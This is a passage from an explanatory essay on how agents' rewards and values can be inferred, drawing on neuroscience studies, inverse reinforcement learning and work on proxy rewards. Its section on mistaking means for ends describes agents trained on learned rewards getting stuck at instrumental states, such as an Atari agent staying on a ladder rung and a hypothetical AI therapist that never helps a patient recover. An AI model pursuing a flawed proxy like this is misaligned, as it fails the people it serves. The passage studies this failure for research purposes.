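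McDannald, Lucantonio and colleagues concluded more broadly from an earlier experiment, in *Ventral striatum and orbitofrontal cortex are both required* (2011), that learning from a change in a reward's identity implies an internal model of the environment, from which the animal can derive what to expect. Later work suggests that even the brain's teaching signal carries information about a reward's identity. *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors* (2019) analysed recordings from rats that received drops of grape or tropical punch drink, which they liked equally. At some points the flavour changed while the number of drops stayed the same. *Identity prediction errors in the human midbrain update reward-identity expectations* (2018) reported a related response in people.

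This makes dopamine a less accurate model of a critic's TD error than the decoding of delays in mice assumed. It also limits what animal results can show about artificial critics. *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex* (2024) points out that an animal can update its predictions to match an outcome's current worth only if it knows the outcome's features, not just the value the outcome had during learning. An ordinary critic's update rule receives only that value, so any knowledge the agent has of flavours must come from elsewhere, such as a separate model of the environment.

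### Different responses to the same cue

A person can react to one cue in several ways, and devaluation may affect only some of them. In *Neural substrates of parallel devaluation-sensitive and devaluation-insensitive Pavlovian learning in humans*, Pool, Pauli and colleagues (2023) showed 29 people five images. Four of the images usually preceded a video of a sweet or salty snack arriving on the left or right of the screen, and the fifth usually had no video after it. The researchers measured pupil width as a response to the snack's worth, and gaze direction as a response to where the snack would appear.

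Participants then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. In the next test, black patches hid the videos so nobody could relearn from seeing the snack arrive. Pupil responses fell more for the images that predicted the unwanted snack. The estimated effect was 0.040, with a 95% interval from 0.023 to 0.057, and the data were about 45 times more probable if there was an effect than if there was none. But people kept looking to the side where the unwanted snack would appear. The estimated effect on gaze was 0.013, with an interval from just below zero to 0.027, and the data were about four times more probable if there was no effect than if there was one.

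A response that ignores devaluation, such as this gaze, may express a belief about where the reward will arrive instead of a stored value. Pool and colleagues note that a good map of the task should produce the same gaze as a habit would, because where a snack arrives does not depend on whether anyone wants it.

The brain scans conflicted with the usual theory more directly. If reward prediction errors train a store of cached values, activity in the regions that carry those errors should be insensitive to devaluation. Activity in a region covering parts of the ventral striatum and the subgenual cingulate cortex followed the errors but was also sensitive to devaluation, though the evidence is modest, at about three to one. Regions that followed errors in predicting events, regardless of the events' value, appeared insensitive to devaluation.

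Garofalo and Robbins (2017), in *Triggering Avoidance*, studied how cues for unpleasant outcomes affected actions that 38 volunteers had learned separately. A cue can increase the particular action associated with the same outcome, or it can make people act more vigorously in general. Devaluing the outcome changed the general effect but not the specific one. The specific effect requires some link to the identity of the outcome, so people can evidently use what an outcome is without taking its current value into account.

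### When any reward that fits is good enough

The practical importance of the ambiguity is disputed. On one view, an engineer who has found a reward that reproduces an agent's behaviour or values does not need to identify the original reward, because a wrong choice will go undetected as long as the reward and the environment stay fixed.

The value of continuing is enough to judge a new option that doesn't change what happens if the agent continues. Suppose the engineer adds the side exit, with a reward of 0.5, to room A and leaves C's reward in place. An agent that chooses well will ignore the exit under all four explanations, because continuing is worth 0.81. If the engineer also removes C's reward, the prediction depends on which rewards and discount produced the value. With the single reward and a discount of 0.9, continuing is now worth nothing, so the agent takes the exit. With a discount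 of 0.5 continuing is worth 0.56, and with a discount of 0 it is still worth 0.81, so in both cases the agent walks past the exit.

Economists call this problem the Lucas critique. In 1976 Robert Lucas objected to predicting the effect of a new government policy from models fitted to the past behaviour of households and firms. People take the policies they expect into account when deciding how to behave, so a new policy would change the patterns those models had estimated. Many economists responded by trying to estimate preferences, which a new policy may not change, and using them to predict the new behaviour.

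*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* makes the same case for inferred rewards, and the walker at the kerb shows how large the difference in behaviour can be. With a randomness bonus of weight 1, his habit fits rewards of −0.79 for crossing, 0.11 for waiting and 10 for coffee, but it fits −0.29, −1.39 and 0 equally well. An observer cannot tell which set is right until the traffic changes. Suppose it grows so heavy that an attempt to cross succeeds only one time in ten and otherwise leaves him at the kerb. Under the first set he now attempts to cross 41% of the time. Under the second he attempts it 75% of the time, as before, because the coffee is worth nothing to him and he is only repeating his old habit.

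### Mistaking means for ends

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that a reward fitting the evidence can fail even in a fixed environment, if someone trains a new agent on it. They start with Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An AI assistant that learns her goals from her choices may treat eating vegetables as an end in itself when it is only a means.

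Their formal example has three states. The common state has a reward of 0. The action "move" takes the agent from there to the instrumental goal with a small probability ε, and otherwise leaves it in the common state. The instrumental goal has a reward of −1. Moving from there leads to the terminal goal, which has a large reward M, and the agent then returns to the common state. The agent can also choose to stay in the common state or at the instrumental goal. Its task is to maximise the average reward per step.

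With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, an agent that always moves spends 15 steps out of 17 in the common state and one in each of the other two. Its average reward is (−1 + 20)/17, or about 1.12. The worst policy reaches the instrumental goal and stays there, so its average reward is −1.

Without discounting, an endless sum of rewards would be infinite, so the values here sum each reward's difference from the best average reward. Relative to the common state, the instrumental goal has a value of 16.8 and the terminal goal 18.9. The instrumental goal is valuable because it leads directly to the reward of 20, even though being there gives a reward of −1.

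Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy reward conflates reward and value to degree β if, after any rescaling and shifting, it equals

(1 − β) × reward + β × value

At β = 0 the proxy is the true reward, and at β = 1 it is the value function. The next table covers β = 0.15.

| State | True reward | Value | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 16.8 | 1.67 |
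| Terminal goal | 20 | 18.9 | 19.8 |

Training on the proxy produces the worst policy under the true reward, even though the two rewards look similar. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal collects 1.67 of proxy reward per step, while one that keeps moving averages only (1.67 + 19.8)/17, or 1.26. At β = 0.1, staying gives 0.78 per step and moving gives 1.22, so training on the proxy still produces the best policy. Staying starts to earn more than moving at about β = 0.126.

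A conflation of 12.6% may not count as slight, but the threshold falls as the terminal reward grows and becomes harder to reach. With M = 1,000 and ε = 1/100, it is about 1.1%, and the damage is greater because the best policy averages 9.8 per step while the proxy's policy still averages −1. Marklund and colleagues prove that, for any fixed degree of conflation, a large enough M and a small enough ε produce the same failure.

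They also show how a standard method can produce complete conflation. Suppose people compare two possible next steps from the same state and prefer one based on the rewards so far plus the value of the state where the step ends. The learning method assumes they consider only the rewards. Because both steps start from the same state, its reward cancels, leaving only the difference in value between the two destinations. Given unlimited comparisons that link all the states, the method learns a reward equal to the value function plus a constant. With ε = 1/15, an agent trained on that reward ends up staying at the instrumental goal whenever M is above about 1.08.

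A reward equal to the value is also the γ = 0 explanation from the corridor, where the rewards were 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Those rewards fit the critic's values exactly. But an agent that receives them, has a discount of 0.9 and can stay in a room will walk to C and stay there forever, for a discounted total of 10 from C onwards, instead of leaving for 1. This happens because each room's value already includes future reward, which the agent then counts again at every step.

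Rewarding valuable states differs from shaping, although it could be defended as merely guiding the agent in the same way. Without a discount, shaping terms cancel around any loop, whereas the agent collects a conflated reward again at every visit. Marklund and colleagues mention a related result by Knox and colleagues (2024), who used the optimal advantage of each action (its action value minus the value of the state) as the reward. The exact advantage preserves the best policies, but agents trained on learned approximations of it did poorly in a set of tasks.

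The example proves that the failure is possible, and the general theorem concerns only these three states. Marklund and colleagues expect the failure when the agent cannot often visit the highly rewarded states but can easily revisit states that have high value and poor reward. They find an instance in earlier Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues (2018). In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the learned reward function rewarded the agent for reaching the top of a ladder on the way to a key, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder that learns to reward short periods of resisting a compulsion. Curing the patient would end those rewards, so the therapist might never build up to longer periods. They concede that learned rewards in practice are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

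### Values in the way possibilities are divided

The experiments so far assume that an agent's goals are in its reward function and its expectations are in its learned values. Aronowitz (2024) argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that this is incomplete for people, whose values may also lie partly in how they divide the world into options and outcomes. They have to make this division, which reinforcement learning calls the state space, before they can assign a value to any option.

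Her main example is Masha, who grew up keeping Jewish religious law and later became an atheist. Her conscious beliefs, feelings and choices are secular, but she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" when she plans lunch, and she still counts days from sunset. Asking "spicy or not?" instead might have led to a different lunch, so her old way of dividing up her options still affects what she does.

Aronowitz considers the reply that a state space only reflects values found elsewhere. She accepts this for an agent that an engineer designs to get through hedge mazes. The engineer fixes the reward first, then picks the state space that gives the best plans for the least computation, so the reward explains the choice of state space. Knowing the state space narrows down the possible rewards but doesn't identify a single one, because the same state space can be best for many combinations of reward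 and expectations.

She argues that people differ because their divisions have other sources and because they keep those divisions as their values change. For example, French speakers tend to mark a new event when a moving figure changes direction, and German speakers do not, which matches how the two languages use verbs of motion. Keeping old divisions may even be sensible, because updating every one whenever a value changes would take a lot of effort and be risky. She concludes that the division is part of what a person values. Masha is ambivalent and could resolve the conflict by changing either side.

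The evidence for separate sources is better than the evidence that these sources carry values. Aronowitz knows of no study that looked for past values in people's present state spaces, and a preference for marking changes of direction is hardly a value. One can also describe Masha as a secular person with a leftover habit of thought. Aronowitz rejects that description because the only remedy it allows is giving up the habit, when following the habit may sometimes be wiser than following the stated preference. In her example, Zaid picks up from his brother a way of planning that takes account of birds, and she thinks this gives him some reason to start caring about them. She admits she is not sure this verdict is intuitive.

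In another of her cases, Hamza cares about birds but sorts the windows he might buy only into single-paned and double-paned, although he knows that the coating matters more to birds. If someone raised the reward for saving birds, he would still be choosing between two kinds of glazing. Similarly, a critic whose states do not distinguish coated from uncoated windows would give both the same value under any reward. If the two values stayed equal after an experiment changed the reward, that would not show that the reward is irrelevant.

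### A predictor with no source but its history

A more radical view is that there is nothing further to find, because if a critic is only a predictor of reward, no fact about the critic makes its value of 0.81 "about" the exit or room A. On this view, there is only the history of how training produced that value.

Three critics can hold the same value table of 0.81, 0.9 and 1 but have different histories. The first learned these values from a single reward at the exit, the second learned them from three separate rewards with a discount of 0, and an engineer typed them into the third. If all three are put in the corridor with the single reward and a discount of 0.9, and that reward is then removed, their values will fall by the same amounts on each walk, because each TD update uses only the current table, the reward received, the discount and the step size. The experiment therefore identifies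 the discount in use now and the rewards that now support the values. It cannot distinguish the three critics, so only training records can show which rewards, if any, produced each critic's values.

The position is convincing for a table of numbers but less so for a neural network, whose internal structure affects how its values respond to a change. The two café networks agree on every value but would adjust differently to a new price of coffee. How each would adjust is already a fact about that network, though it does not identify a unique reward.

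A value's history may also not be the only thing that determines what it is about. A fuel gauge moved from one car to another shows the fuel in the second car. Similarly, the typed-in 0.81 comes to be about the exit's reward once training ties it to that reward, so that removing the reward would lower it. On this account, a value's present source can differ from its past one.
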